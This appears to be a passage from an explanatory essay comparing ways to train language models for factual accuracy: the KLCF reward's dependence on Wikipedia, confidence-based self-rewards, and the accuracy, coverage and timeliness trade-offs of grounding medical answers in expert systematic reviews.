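KLCF improved all three measures, and models with 7 and 32 billion parameters also benefited. Using the truthfulness score alone produced the fewest false claims but cut recall on another test, LongWiki, from 0.661 to 0.369. KLCF's advantage also depended on the starting model. When Li and colleagues started with a version that had already received further training, using FActScore as the reward gave a slightly higher FActScore than KLCF (57.6% against 55.7%) but much less correct detail. KLCF needed 20 hours of preparation, but then calculated its rewards about five times as fast.

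KLCF emphasizes the model's own knowledge, but its second step relies on Wikipedia's editors. Suppose the original model answers 1515 five times and 1492 three times, and the checker finds only the faulty table. The checklist would then include 1492, and the scoring model would learn from 1515 as an example of a false claim. A Wikipedia error can enter the checklist only if the model already makes the same claim at least once in eight attempts, so KLCF is more likely to strengthen an error the model already makes than to teach a new one. But a model that learned from Wikipedia and its many copies will have picked up many of Wikipedia's errors.

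Without the Wikipedia check, the reward would no longer depend on the editors, but it would reflect the model's own mistakes instead. If the reward depended on the model's confidence, a confident wrong answer (1505) could earn a higher reward than a hesitant correct one (1515). Nobody could look up who introduced the error or correct it with an edit. The model that judged its own claims also improved less than the one trained with KLCF and left out much more, although the two methods differ in other ways.

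Li and colleagues acknowledge that their reward could reinforce the original model's mistakes. They address this with the check against Wikipedia, which restores the editors' influence. The method is also designed not to teach new facts, so a model that has never encountered the right date can't learn it this way.

### A smaller corpus reviewed by experts

A systematic review in medicine gathers the studies on a narrow question, such as whether a drug prevents strokes. Its authors normally set out their method in advance, search several databases, judge the quality of each study and state how certain the combined evidence is. They also sign the review and declare their interests. A developer who ties a model to such reviews asks users to trust a few specialists who can answer for their work, rather than a large group of mostly anonymous volunteers.

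It is uncertain how much this would improve accuracy. The tests of KnowRL, CorVer, KLCF and the binary reward did not use a corpus of reviews, and audits have had conflicting results on whether other reference works are more accurate than Wikipedia.

A more accurate corpus can also help less if it covers fewer questions. Suppose, for illustration, that reviews are right on 99% of the questions they cover, Wikipedia on 95%, and the model alone on 90%. If the reviews cover 20% of users' medical questions and Wikipedia covers 80%, a model that follows its corpus wherever it can would have an accuracy of:

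- Reviews: 0.2 × 0.99 + 0.8 × 0.90 = 91.8%
- Wikipedia: 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.90 = 94.0%

The reviews would have to cover more than 44% of the questions to do better overall. They could still be better for drug doses, where avoiding a few serious errors matters more than the average. If Wikipedia covered everything in the reviews, a developer could also use the reviews where they exist and Wikipedia for the other 60% of questions it covers, which would give an accuracy of 94.8%.

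Reviews are also slow, often taking more than a year to prepare. If a safety warning appears a week after publication, the review won't include it until its next update. Wikipedia's editors are often late to add such warnings too, but any of them can add one the day it appears.

The model can also drop the qualifications that experts put into a review. Singha Roy and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Peters and Chin-Yee, in which ten language models produced about 4,900 summaries of scientific texts. The models' summaries were nearly five times as likely as human ones to generalise too far. For example, a review might conclude that weak evidence suggests a drug helps older patients, and the model might tell a user of any age that the drug works.

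Expert review doesn't guarantee that someone has checked every source. In a survey reported in *GhostCite* (2026), 23 of 30 peer reviewers said they did not thoroughly check references, and 24 had never suspected that a submission contained a fake one. They reviewed research papers in general, whereas people who write systematic reviews should read the studies they include. But those studies have passed through the same kind of peer review, and a fabricated trial that looks sound could still enter the corpus with an expert's approval.
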